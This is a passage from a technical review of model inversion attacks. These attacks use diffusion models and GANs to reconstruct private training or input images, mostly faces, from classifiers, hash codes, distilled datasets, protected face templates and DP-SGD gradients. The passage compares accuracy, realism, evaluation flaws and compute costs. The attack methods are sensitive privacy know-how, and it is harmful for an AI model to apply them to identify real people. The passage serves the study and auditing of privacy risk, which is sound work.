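However, GANs can also produce a low FID. With CelebA as public data and VGG16 as the target, Variational Model Inversion had an FID of 20.61, better than Diff-MI's, but an accuracy of only 54.60%. Plug & Play Attacks, with FFHQ, had an FID of 24.79 and an accuracy of 19.53%. Diffusion's advantage is therefore that, among these attacks, only Diff-MI came close to PLG-MI's accuracy while keeping its images realistic.

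Plug & Play Attacks uses a high-resolution generator, so small images put it at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at 224 × 224 pixels, using a latent diffusion model in Diff-MI. Diff-MI reached 91.38% accuracy with an FID of 57.51, compared with 77.26% and 64.11 for Plug & Play Attacks. Part of the difference may come from Diff-MI training its generator for this one target model, which Plug & Play Attacks deliberately avoids.

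### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning through the target model raised Diff-MI's accuracy on VGG16 from 75.87% to 93.47% but worsened FID from 20.95 to 23.82. No other component that Li and colleagues tested affected accuracy as much. Replacing their loss with PLG-MI's max-margin loss lowered accuracy to 91.20%, and leaving out the final gradient attack lowered it to 90.47%. Both changes also worsened FID slightly, so fine-tuning was the only one of the three components that improved accuracy but made the images less realistic. Increasing the number of rivals in the loss beyond 20 also raises accuracy and worsens FID, which Li and colleagues interpret as overfitting to meaningless features of the target model.

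Crowd workers also compared pairs of reconstructions, judging which image looked more realistic and which looked more like three real photographs of the person. The table shows how often the workers chose full Diff-MI.

| Compared with | More realistic | More like the person |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 68.97% | 68.92% |
| KED-MI | 88.80% | 78.37% |
| PLG-MI | 85.92% | 73.44% |
| Diff-MI without fine-tuning | 33.22% | 47.18% |

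Workers preferred the version without fine-tuning in two thirds of the choices on realism and a slight majority of those on likeness, although the fine-tuned version scored almost 18 points higher with the evaluation classifier. On likeness, they also chose Diff-MI over PLG-MI slightly more often than over GMI, even though GMI had a lower accuracy than PLG-MI, at 23.40%.

Li and colleagues suggest that people lean towards the more realistic image when they judge likeness, so the second question would partly repeat the first. Fine-tuning may also add features that classifiers use and people don't notice. The study can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that the extra 18 points of accuracy did not make the faces more recognisable to people.

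### Birds and chest X-rays

Diff-MI led on both accuracy and FID when the private images weren't faces. On a classifier for 50 bird species, it reached 79.20% accuracy with an FID of 58.06, compared with 70.60% and 116.91 for PLG-MI. The medical target was a classifier for 14 findings in chest X-rays, and healthy X-rays from the same collection served as the public images. Diff-MI reached 63.50% with an FID of 69.24, compared with 52.86% and 100.74 for KED-MI, the most accurate GAN attack in this test.

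With public images from CheXpert, a different collection, Diff-MI's accuracy rose to 70.36%, with an FID of 74.40. KED-MI scored 50.50% and PLG-MI 34.00%. The public images from the original collection were all labeled "no finding", whereas CheXpert also includes diseased lungs, which probably gave the diffusion model more to learn from.

These results are less certain than those for faces, for two reasons. Li and colleagues found that the GAN attacks were very sensitive to their settings on new datasets, so some of Diff-MI's lead may reflect tuning. They also write that the evaluation classifiers were trained on the public images, which include none of the private bird species and only healthy X-rays. This is presumably an error in the text, but it leaves unclear how those classifiers were trained.

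A successful reconstruction in the medical test shows what the classifier has learned is typical of a disease, not an individual patient's X-ray. The privacy risk is therefore lower than for faces, where each class is a person, unless a class contains very few patients. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* raises the related concern that a typical example might depict a rare condition.

### Hash codes instead of labels

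Some image-search systems use deep hashing, in which a network converts each image into a short binary code so that similar images get similar codes. These systems return neither labels nor scores. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the pseudo-label method to them. The attacker can submit images and read their codes, but has no codes of private images and no list of classes.

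Their attack, DHMI, creates its own classes by clustering the hash codes of public faces. It estimates a central code for each cluster from the bit patterns that occur most often nearby. It then gives each public face its nearest centre as a pseudo-label and trains a conditional diffusion model of Liu and colleagues' design on the labelled faces. This works because hashing networks tend to gather each private person's codes around one centre, and other people's codes fall around the same centres. For 64-bit codes on CelebA, the estimated centres differed from the true ones by 2.41 bits on average, compared with 22.75 for random centres.

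DHMI generates 40 faces per centre, keeps the best five and refines them. A hash code provides no gradient, so the attacker trains three substitute classifiers on GAN-generated faces with pseudo-labels. DHMI then repeats the last 100 denoising steps, using the substitutes' gradients to move each intermediate image towards the intended class.

The table gives attack accuracy for 64-bit codes. All four attacks used the same estimated centres. The two older label-only attacks, BREP-MI and LOKT, use GANs.

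| Private images | Public images | BREP-MI | LOKT | Liu and colleagues | DHMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 40.6% | 70.0% | 51.0% | 79.6% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 48.0% | 90.4% | 60.8% | 88.8% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 34.4% | 68.0% | 48.8% | 73.6% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 20.0% | 33.6% | 42.8% | 56.0% |

This is also an independent test of the original label-only diffusion attack. It loses clearly to LOKT when the public and private images come from the same collection, and wins when they don't. Using a diffusion model is therefore not enough to beat a good GAN attack. DHMI's advantage comes largely from the substitute classifiers, an idea it takes from LOKT. On 128-bit codes, the diffusion model of Liu and colleagues scored 50.8%. Refining the results with the substitutes raised this to 66.4%, and choosing candidates partly by how far their codes were from the centre raised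 it to 72.2%.

To score the attacks, Zhao and colleagues matched the estimated centres to the true ones. A real attacker couldn't do this, so they would end up with a set of unnamed faces.

### Attacking a distilled dataset

In another 2026 attack, the outsider can't query the target model. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one that trains models to similar accuracy. The synthetic images often look like noise, so an owner might consider them safe to publish. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that recent distillation methods preserve too much information about the real data, because they make a model's weights follow nearly the same path during training as they would on that data.

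The attacker downloads the synthetic set, trains a local model on it, and infers from how the training loss falls which distillation method and network architecture the owner used. In most tests, a classifier picked the right combination out of 20 more than 75% of the time. The attacker can then train a close copy of the owner's model and inspect all of the copy's weights.

The inversion stage trains a conditional diffusion model on auxiliary images, guided by the local model. The local model needs a clean image to classify, but an image computed from predicted noise is unreliable at high noise levels. Chen and colleagues therefore use two networks. One predicts the noise, which gives a rough estimate of the clean image. The other refines this estimate into x̂₀ and also outputs a map r of weights between 0 and 1. Each sampling step adds the update based on x̂₀, weighted by r, to the update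 based on the predicted noise, weighted by 1 − r.

Since x̂₀ is an image, the attacker can apply further losses to it. The classification loss is the local model's cross-entropy for the intended class. The trajectory loss is

‖η · ∇L(x̂₀)‖² / ‖τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ‖²,

where τᵢ are the local model's weights after epoch i of training on the synthetic set, η is the learning rate and ∇L(x̂₀) is the gradient that the generated image would produce. Chen and colleagues intend it to make generated images train the model along the same path as the synthetic set. As printed, though, the loss is lowest when the gradient is zero. It rewards images that the local model already classifies confidently, which is nearly what the classification loss does.

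The ablation results fit this reading. On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy was 47% with neither loss, 68% with the trajectory loss alone, 91% with the classification loss alone and 94% with both.

These figures are weak evidence that private images were recovered. CIFAR-10's classes are categories such as horses and trucks, and any convincing picture of a horse counts as a success for "horse". A class-conditional generator trained on public photographs could produce one without access to the owner's data. Chen and colleagues also count a reconstruction as a member of the private dataset if the classifier assigns it to the right class, which is a much weaker condition than matching a training image.

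The auxiliary data make the results even harder to interpret. They include the 20% of the original training set that the owner held back from distillation, as well as CINIC-10, which contains images from CIFAR-10. Unless Chen and colleagues removed the overlap, their diffusion model trained on some of the private images. Adding the two losses reduced the average distance to the nearest private image in feature space from 1,048 to 489, so the local model does steer the generator towards the private classes. A comparison with an equally good local model trained on other images of the same classes would give better evidence of a leak.

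### PriDM: completing a partly hidden photograph

An attacker who already has part of a private photograph can try to recover that specific photograph. *PriDM* (Pang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to fill in what is missing from training images that have been masked, blurred or compressed, such as a portrait with the lower half of the face covered. The method uses public images suited to the same task as the target model.

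It relies on range-null space decomposition. Suppose the attacker sees y = Ax, where x is the private image and A is a known linear operation such as masking. For any proposal x̃ from the diffusion model, the image

x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A) · x̃

agrees exactly with what the attacker sees. A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which undoes the operation as far as possible, and I leaves an image unchanged. With a mask, the first term keeps the visible pixels and the second takes the hidden ones from the proposal. If the attacker sees (0.2, ?, 0.7) and the model proposes (0.3, 0.5, 0.6), the result is (0.2, 0.5, 0.7). Making this correction during sampling, and not only at the end, lets later steps adapt the invented pixels to the visible ones.

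Pang and colleagues report images about twice as good as those of existing methods, and a success rate of almost 100% on compressed and blurred images. These rates aren't comparable with those of Diff-MI or the label-only attack, because those attacks start without any private pixels. A blurred portrait often shows who the person is before any attack begins. In a masked image, the visible pixels are certain to be right, but the attack still has to reconstruct a hidden mouth or scar from the diffusion model and whatever the target model reveals about that person.

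## Whether sharper reconstructions reveal more private information

A reconstruction x̂ depends on the private image x only through the target model's response y, as long as the generator did not train on x itself. The data-processing inequality of information theory therefore gives

I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A better generator can't raise the right-hand side, which depends on the target model. It can raise the left-hand side if earlier inverse networks failed to use everything in the response. But it can also leave the left-hand side where it was and replace blur with likely details, and the resulting images may look just as good.

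### The prior-only baseline

Suppose that 80% of the faces in the prior have brown eyes, the rest have blue, and the response contains nothing about eye colour. A generator that always draws brown eyes is right 80% of the time, while one that draws the two colours at their frequencies in the prior is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Neither leaks anything, because an attacker could make the same guesses without the target model. Switching from the second generator to the first therefore raises accuracy by 12 percentage points without increasing leakage.

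Suppose another attack draws the right eye colour for every brown-eyed person and half of the blue-eyed people. It is right 90% of the time, which is 10 points better than the best guess from the prior alone, and those 10 points are the leak. The leak is easier to see among blue-eyed people, where accuracy rises from zero to 50%.

*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same comparison to define reconstruction privacy. It compares how often the best possible attacker who sees a system's output fails to come within a distance r of any private image with how often the best single guess made without the output fails to do so. The system protects privacy if the two rates are close. In the eye-colour example, the attacker fails 10% of the time and the guess fails 20% of the time.

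The baseline can account for most of an attack's apparent success. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared two ways to infer a missing field in a person's record: attacks that use a model, and imputation, which uses only general correlations in the data. Imputation outperformed three of the four black-box attacks and roughly matched the fourth. Several of the image attacks described earlier lack such a comparison, including the label-only diffusion attack on face classifiers.

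### What the scores reward

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) explains why realistic images are so persuasive. Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from brain scans used to find realistic output very hard to produce, so a realistic image suggested that the method had worked. Diffusion models broke this link. Let T mean that a reconstruction carries information about its particular target, and R that it looks realistic. Bayes' rule gives

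Pr(T | R) / Pr(not T | R) = [Pr(R | T) / Pr(R | not T)] × [Pr(T) / Pr(not T)].

With a diffusion model, both probabilities in the first bracket are close to 1, so realism leaves the odds unchanged.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) contrasts this with an identification test, in which the reconstruction has to match its own target among 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might pass with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01. If 10% of reconstructions are genuine, a realistic one still has a 10% chance of being genuine, while one that passes the test has a 91% chance. The candidates have to be similar, though. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of the same field, points out that when candidates come from different categories, a reconstruction can pass by matching only the category. If only one of the 100 pictures shows a horse, any generic horse will match it.

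Distortion scores use the true image, but PSNR favours the blurred average. In tests by Wen and colleagues on a classifier trained on 20,000 faces, Yang and colleagues' inverse network had a higher PSNR than PLG-MI (14.25 decibels against 11.51), although PLG-MI's faces were far more realistic. SSIM can be just as misleading. DeepDream, which searches over pixels with smoothness penalties, scored 0.346 and PLG-MI only 0.161, although Wen and colleagues consider DeepDream poor on faces.

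*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared such scores with human judgements of how much the reconstructions from 14 target models revealed. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.29 for SSIM, 0.40 for LPIPS and 0.56 for FID. If there are no ties, the scores put two models in the same order as people did about 65%, 70% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. FID agreed best with people even though it does not compare each reconstruction with its original, perhaps because people find clear pictures more revealing, as the raters of Diff-MI's faces may have done.

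### Asking people and multimodal models

Attack accuracy is meant to measure whether a reconstruction shows the intended person, but it relies on a classifier trained on the same people and for the same task as the target model. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* rescored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. Gemini compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the intended person to judge whether they showed the same individual. The table gives results for ResNet-18 classifiers trained on FaceScrub (the first three rows) and VGG16 classifiers trained on CelebA (the remaining rows). IF-GMI is a GAN search that also adjusts the generator's internal features, and MetFaces is a collection of faces from artworks.

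| Attack and public images | Accepted by standard classifier | Accepted by Gemini | Classifier's acceptance rate where Gemini said no | Classifier's acceptance rate where Gemini said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play Attacks, FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% | 94.58% |
| IF-GMI, FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 94.60% | 98.22% |
| IF-GMI, MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% | 90.91% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% | 98.46% |
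| PLG-MI, FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% | 88.49% | 88.86% |
| KED-MI, CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% | 69.80% | 74.59% |

In most rows, the last two columns are within five points of each other. They would differ widely if the classifier could pick out the images that Gemini recognised. For KED-MI, the overall rates nearly match, at 73% and 70%, but the two evaluators barely agree on which images succeeded.

Gemini also makes mistakes. With real FaceScrub photographs, it answered yes for 93.84% of same-person pairs and 4.41% of different-person pairs. To check it on reconstructions, the study had four people judge each of 300 images and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted, but also 22.88% of those they rejected. In a second comparison in the same paper, Gemini accepted 15.13% of the images that people rejected, while the standard classifier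 accepted 43.70%. The classifier therefore does worse than Gemini by human standards, but not as badly as suggested by the table's rates of 70% to 99%, which treat every answer from Gemini as correct.

Gemini's errors also inflate its acceptance rates. If its error rates on the 215 images applied to Plug & Play Attacks, people would accept only about 8% of the reconstructions, or 17% with the lower error rate, compared with Gemini's 28.37%. Gemini's 4.41% acceptance rate for photographs of other people is a rough prior-only baseline. IF-GMI with MetFaces falls below this baseline, so it recovered no identity that Gemini could detect, despite an attack accuracy of 72.50%. A stricter baseline would use strangers of the same sex and similar age, whom Gemini would presumably accept more often.

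The paper attributes the classifier's mistakes to adversarial features, patterns that several classifiers associate with a person but people don't see. As a control, it assigned random FFHQ faces to random FaceScrub identities. The standard classifier accepted 0.94% of these, compared with 89.04% of the Plug & Play reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. The control shows that the attack put something into the images that the classifier responds to, but this could also be a partial likeness, such as the right jaw on an otherwise wrong face.

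Standard classifiers can also miss real likenesses. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* scored the same saved images with an ordinary classifier and with one trained to withstand adversarial patterns, which makes it rely more on visible features. For an undefended FaceScrub model, attack accuracy was 82.3% with the ordinary classifier and 46.3% with the robust one. For a target model that had also been trained to be robust, it was 43.0% with the ordinary classifier and 90.1% with the robust one. The paper doesn't treat either classifier as ground truth. A low score may also just reflect a weak attack. Changing the loss and raising the learning rate tenfold increased accuracy on an undefended CelebA model from 45.9% to 69.5%. *From Measurement to Mitigation* warns that a failed inversion doesn't prove privacy, since the outcome depends on the prior and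 the computing budget.

Some attacks still succeed when people judge the reconstructions. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) attacked models fine-tuned to answer the question "Who is the person in the image?" with a name. Using white-box access, they searched for a StyleGAN2 face that makes the model produce the intended name. Crowd workers who could see the private photographs accepted 61.21% of the reconstructions, and the rate from a multimodal evaluator was 61.01% on FaceScrub.

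Nearly all of this rescoring covers GAN attacks. The 27 set-ups include no diffusion attack, so nobody knows how much the published accuracies of diffusion attacks on classifiers would fall under the same test.

### Defining a reconstruction

Wen and colleagues argue that the field lacks an agreed definition of success, and propose one. Under their definition, a reconstruction attack takes a target model and some stated extra knowledge, and must return a dataset the same size as the private one, so an attacker can't succeed by generating every possible image. The attacker may generate more images and discard the worst, but can't use the private data to choose, which excludes a common flaw. *Seeing Without Seeing* notes that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result.

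An attack succeeds to within ε if the distance between the reconstructed and private datasets is at most ε. Wen and colleagues measure that distance with FID for the whole collection, and with the average distance from each reconstruction to its nearest private image. Their coverage measure is the nearest-match share, which fell as the training set grew. It penalises an attack that returns a thousand copies of one portrait. The definition doesn't subtract a prior-only baseline, so a generator of typical faces could come within a large ε of a private collection of faces without any access to the model.

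In one experiment, Wen and colleagues measured realism and likeness separately. They attacked face classifiers trained on six datasets of increasing size, all containing the same 1,000 target photographs. For each photograph, they showed GPT-4o one reconstruction from each classifier, asked which was most like the original, and took the majority of five answers. With PLG-MI, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the classifier trained on 1,000 images for 325 photographs, and the one from the classifier trained on 20,000 images for 68. PLG-MI's FID improved from 127.7 to 85.1 between the same two classifiers. The larger training set made the reconstructions more realistic but less like the people in the photographs, probably because the classifier had memorised less about each person.

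### Auditing differentially private training

*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) measured what a prior contributes when the private signal has a known strength. The attack targeted training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probabilities of a procedure's possible outputs. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each training example's gradient at C and then adds Gaussian noise. The attack used gradients rather than a finished model's responses, but the prior plays the same role in both settings.

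The attacker controls the model's architecture and sees the gradients, as a malicious server might when many devices train a shared model. The attacker places a fully connected layer, h = Wx + b, at the front of the network, where x is the input. The gradient of the loss L with respect to row i of W is (∂L/∂hᵢ) · x, and the gradient with respect to bᵢ is ∂L/∂hᵢ. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly. For two pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 and a bias gradient of 0.5, the weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.4, and dividing them by 0.5 gives the original pixel values.

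With DP-SGD, a variant of this attack yields a darkened, noisy copy of the image,

x/λ + noise, with λ = max(‖x‖/C, 1).

Multiplying by λ restores the brightness but also amplifies the noise. If the noise originally has standard deviation s and the gradient was shortened, the noise in each pixel now has standard deviation λs = ‖x‖/μ, where μ = C/s is the signal-to-noise ratio and a lower μ means more privacy.

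Diffusion models are trained to remove noise from images, so Schwethelm and colleagues start denoising from the noisy image instead of from pure noise. They begin at the step that matches the image's noise level, which is the first t for which √(1/aₜ − 1) exceeds that level. In the schedule described earlier, step 250 corresponds to a noise level of 0.95. They omit the fresh noise that a sampler normally adds at each step, so the result stays closer to what the gradient contained.

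The experiments used 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet, none of which the diffusion models had trained on. With weak privacy, the attack recovered much of the original from what looked like noise. Around μ = 20, the reconstructions began to depart from the originals but kept broad attributes such as gender and the main colours. At μ = 5 and below, they were no more similar to the originals than unrelated test images were to each other on average. They still looked plausible, so a viewer who saw only the reconstructions would not have noticed that the attack had stopped recovering private information.

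The strength of the prior changed these thresholds. Schwethelm and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 model on the similar CIFAR-100, then an ImageNet model on faces and on chest X-rays. The more the private images differed from the model's training data, the less noise it took to bring reconstructions down to the baseline. With little noise, even the mismatched models gave reasonable reconstructions.

Two existing theoretical bounds miss this effect. The first, reconstruction robustness, limits the probability that an attack comes within a chosen error of the private image, given the attacker's prior. In principle it could describe any prior, but researchers can compute it only for an attacker who picks the private image from a list of candidates, here 256. This bound predicted nearly perfect reconstructions at noise levels where the diffusion attack did much worse. The second bound, by Ziller and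 colleagues, assumes an attacker who knows nothing about images and keeps the noisy copy, and it predicted larger errors than the diffusion attack made. A real attacker is between the two, because they know what faces look like but don't have a list that includes the private image.

The second bound also becomes less accurate as images grow. If an image's pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the noise per pixel at μ = 20 is 1.4 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 11 for a 256 × 256 one. A bound based on pixel error therefore makes the larger image seem much safer, even though it has 64 times as many pixels and a diffusion model can combine the evidence from all of them. The gap between the bound and the attack widened with image size.

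These reconstructions do not break the guarantee of differential privacy, which holds whatever the attacker already knows. The diffusion model adds no information about the private image beyond what the noisy gradient contains. It makes that information visible and adds invented details around it.

In the main tests, the attacker gets one gradient per image. Schwethelm and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, attacking the combined gradient of 64 images in a small residual network. The diffusion model recovered recognisable features of many of them, though with a μ of 1,000. This μ isn't comparable with the others, because the rest of the network's gradient takes up much of the allowed length C.

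### Telling recovered detail from invented detail

A prior-only control runs the attack with an empty response, or with one from a different image, and scores the results as usual. If the real attack scores higher than the control, the difference comes from the response. Zhang and colleagues ran such a control when they tested GMI, and realistic faces generated without the target model scored zero. The same control would help interpret FIA-Flow's recognition scores, which rose when a generative model sharpened blurred images. Because the control gives an average over many images, it can't show whether a scar in one reconstruction is real. The control must also use everything else the attacker knows, including any prompt, such as "blue sky".

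Re-encoding passes the reconstruction through the target model and compares the new response with the observed one. If the target model is deterministic and the responses differ, the reconstruction is wrong somewhere. If they match, any detail that doesn't affect the response may still be invented. In the earlier two-pixel example, every pair with the right sum would pass. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows this limit in accelerated MRI, where the scanner takes fewer measurements. It added small details, some based on real abnormalities, to brain scans and simulated the measurements. The reconstructions hardly changed, so a real abnormality of that kind would be missing from a reconstruction that still passed the check.

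Optimisation-based attacks can pass a re-encoding test by design, since they search for an input that produces a matching response. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) notes that unsupported details can persist in diffusion reconstructions even when the sampler repeatedly corrects the reconstructions to fit the measurement.

An attacker can check whether samples agree without access to the private image, and Rombach and colleagues' method already allowed this. Details that recur across samples are likely to be right because, if the generator samples perfectly from p(x | y), the private image is another draw from that distribution. Two samples are then, on average, as far from each other as either is from the private image. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this with five samples per image and found that the average similarity among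 the samples closely tracked their similarity to the original on all three datasets. In their examples, hair colour stayed consistent down to μ = 20 and gender down to μ = 5.

The check fails if the samples vary too little, as Perera and colleagues' may, because they then agree on wrong details. It also measures whether a detail is correct rather than whether the response leaked it. If 80% of faces in the prior have brown eyes and the response carries no information, five samples will all have brown eyes 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. An attacker who believes them will usually be right, but would have been right as often without the response. Comparing the samples' agreement with the agreement among samples drawn without any response would separate leakage from correctness.

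Changing the auxiliary data tests whether a detail came from the attacker's own images. Wen and colleagues replaced the public auxiliary images with a similar but distinct collection, for example FFHQ in place of CelebA. They found that the GAN attacks performed moderately worse, and concluded that these attacks do more than copy their auxiliary data. That is reasonable, but two collections of faces share many regularities, and a detail that survives the change may come from those. A detail that disappears may still come from the private data, because the new generator may be unable to draw it.

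Planting an unusual detail in the private data avoids some of this ambiguity. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on images, some of which had a black square in the corner. GMI reproduced the square clearly, as did DeepInversion, which searches over pixels and also matches statistics stored in the network. Yang and colleagues' inverse network never reproduced it, even when its auxiliary images contained the square. The test is most convincing when the auxiliary images lack the planted detail, since a prior for faces is unlikely to produce a black square by itself. But a mark shared by many training images is much easier to recover than a detail unique to one person, such as a scar.

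Zhou and colleagues recommend that studies report how close reconstructions are to the target alongside attack success, because no single metric is enough to establish inversion.

### An imperfect likeness can still identify someone

If a neighbour or a face-recognition service can identify someone from a reconstructed image, the attack has exposed that person, no matter how much of the image the generator invented. The person may not care whether details such as freckles are accurate.

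Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for this argument in *FaceLinkGen*. They attacked systems that convert a face photograph into a protected template on the user's device, so that a server can recognise the person without seeing the face. The attacker is the server, which can submit faces to the conversion and read the templates. It trains a network to turn templates into ArcFace embeddings, then uses Arc2Face to generate a new portrait of the person from each embedding.

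The test used 2,000 people who were not in the training data. Two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon, checked whether each portrait showed the same person as the original photograph. The table compares the attack with an ordinary inverse network that predicts pixels.

| Protection | Inverse network, Face++ | Inverse network, Amazon | Regenerated portrait, Face++ | Regenerated portrait, Amazon |
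|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| PartialFace | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| DecoyFace | 1.4% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 74.9% |

Face++ was set to accept about one impostor in 100,000, so faces generated from the prior alone would almost never be accepted, and almost all of this success comes from the templates. For MinusFace and PartialFace, the services accepted the portraits almost as often as the inverse network's images, even though the portraits were less similar to the originals.

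DecoyFace mixes another person's face into the template. The inverse network returned a convincing face of that other person, so anyone who trusted the picture would have identified the wrong person. The regenerated portraits usually showed the right person, although they didn't reproduce the photograph. The attacker could also search a database of faces without a portrait, because the recovered embedding is enough.

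## What the attacks cost in data, training and computation

An attacker who wants a single photograph has different costs from one who intercepts a camera's features all day. If an attack has a fixed cost F and then costs c for each image, n reconstructions cost

F + n · c.

For a training-based attack, F covers the queries to the target model, the auxiliary images and the training, while c covers only the sampling steps for each image. A per-image search that reuses a public generator needs almost no setup, but every image requires a full search, s. The training-based attack uses fewer resources overall once the number of images, n, exceeds F / (s − c).

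The table separates the two kinds of cost. The first three search times are for the deepest layer of CLIP's vision transformer.

| Attack | Data for training | Training for each target | Each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with total variation | None | None | 20,000 iterations (6 min 42 s per run) |
| GLASS | None, if a suitable GAN exists | None | 20,000 iterations (21 min to 1 h 37 min per run) |
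| DRAG | None | None | 4,000 iterations (32 min 52 s per run) |
| *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, white-box | None | None | 1,500 iterations of 20 sampling steps |
| Diff-MI, bird classifier | 8,899 public images | 50,000 iterations on two A40 GPUs, then fine-tuning | A search with the trained diffusion model |
| Ginver, CIFAR-10 | Features of 7,200 images | One inverse network | One pass (under 0.01 s) |
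| DIA | 40,000 pairs | A diffusion model from scratch | 1,000 sampling steps |
| FIA-Flow, as published | 4,096 pairs | Two stages of 64,000 iterations | 1 sampling step |
| FIA-Flow, shared training | 68,410 pairs | 103 A100-hours | 1 sampling step |
| Perera and colleagues | 68,410 pairs | 56 A100-hours | 20 sampling steps |
| The same with reflow | 68,410 pairs | 111 A100-hours | 1 sampling step |

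### Pairs and queries

Unlike black-box Ginver, most training-based attacks need only one query per training pair. Perera and colleagues make all their queries before training starts and never need the target model again.

FIA-Flow needs about a tenth as many pairs as DIA, and *What Your Features Reveal* tests it with even fewer. The table gives FIA-Flow's results on ResNet-50's deepest stage. Recognition is the share of reconstructions that a classifier labels correctly.

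| Pairs | PSNR | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20.31 | 36.8% |
| 1,024 | 20.04 | 27.7% |
| 256 | 19.45 | 31.1% |
| 128 | 19.01 | 27.7% |

Cutting the number of pairs from 4,096 to 128 raises the squared error by about 35% and lowers recognition by a quarter. Recognition is higher with 256 pairs than with 1,024, but each figure comes from 1,000 test images and one training run, so the difference may be due to chance.

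The paper attributes this efficiency to FIA-Flow's alignment network. But the pretrained generator probably matters more for recognition, since the alignment network alone reached only 4.4% with all 4,096 pairs, far below what the complete attack achieved with 128. DIA has no such generator to start from, which may be why it uses so many more pairs.

Using fewer training pairs doesn't necessarily reduce computation. Each of FIA-Flow's two training stages processes 512,000 examples at a batch size of 8, which is 125 passes over 4,096 pairs. The same schedule would make 4,000 passes over 128 pairs.

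*What Your Features Reveal* also argues that per-image searches are easy to detect because they send so many queries. This is true only of black-box searches. A white-box attacker has a copy of the device's layers and can run the whole search privately.

Black-box searches also have to work without gradients. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, the GAN search reached a PSNR of 33.10 decibels at an early layer of a face classifier when it used gradients, but only 19.26 with a gradient-free optimiser. An ordinary inverse network, which needs only pairs, scored 25.13 at the same layer. For an attacker without the model's parameters, training an inverse network may therefore be the better choice even for a single photograph.

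### Training time

Perera and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of training times, since they trained several methods on the same images and started both flow models, their own and FIA-Flow, from Stable Diffusion 2.1. On ConvNeXt features, their method took 56 hours of computation on an A100 GPU and FIA-Flow took 103. They attribute the difference to the loss, because FIA-Flow's training decodes latents into images to compute pixel and perceptual errors, while their method compares only latents.

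The 103 hours are for a version of FIA-Flow that Perera and colleagues modified. They fine-tuned the whole network on 68,410 pairs because full fine-tuning gave better results on all five of their target models. The original attack trains only small added matrices, on 4,096 pairs, so it may need much less computation to train, with somewhat worse results.

Diff-MI trains a new diffusion model from scratch for every target classifier. In the tests on birds and chest X-rays, Li and colleagues pretrained it for 50,000 iterations with 150 images per batch, or 7.5 million training examples. Each reconstruction also needs its own search, so Diff-MI requires a lot of computation both to set up and to reconstruct each image.

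Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning only three layers of the diffusion model's middle block gave the best accuracy and FID, but they fine-tuned five because three took too long to converge. They list the extra computation as a limitation and suggest that using pretrained diffusion models might reduce it.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a search takes five minutes per image. Training for 56 hours takes 3,360 minutes, so it saves time overall only after 3,360 / 5 = 672 images, ignoring sampling time. If sampling takes two seconds per image, the threshold rises only to 677. For FIA-Flow, which trains for 103 hours, the threshold is 1,236 images, again ignoring sampling time.

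Lei and colleagues measured search times on a server with RTX A6000 GPUs. DRAG took 32 minutes and 52 seconds. If that is the time for one image, DRAG's total search time would exceed 56 hours of training by the 103rd image. The pixel search is faster and would pass 56 hours at 502 images. GLASS with its ImageNet generator took 1 hour and 37 minutes and would pass it at 35.

These figures could be off by a factor of ten, because Lei and colleagues' table of times doesn't give the number of images per run. If DRAG processed ten images at once, each would take about 3.3 minutes and the break-even point would be about 1,020 images. The hardware also differs. If an A100 ran DRAG twice as fast as an A6000, the estimate of 103 images would double.

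Batching may also explain an inconsistency in the Ginver paper. Yin and colleagues write that existing searches take minutes to recover a single image, but their table gives 77 to 992 seconds for 100 images, or at most 10 seconds each. A search that handles many images in parallel could take minutes to finish and still average a few seconds per image. The trained network needed 0.46 to 1.37 seconds for the same 100 images. At the deepest layer of the face classifier, it saves about 9.9 seconds per image, so each hour of training is offset by the time saved on 364 images.

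The break-even calculation compares computing time, not quality. Perera and colleagues tested only black-box methods, while DRAG uses the parameters of the device's layers. The two papers also test attacks on different networks at different resolutions. An attacker who has those parameters might still prefer DRAG for a few important photographs.

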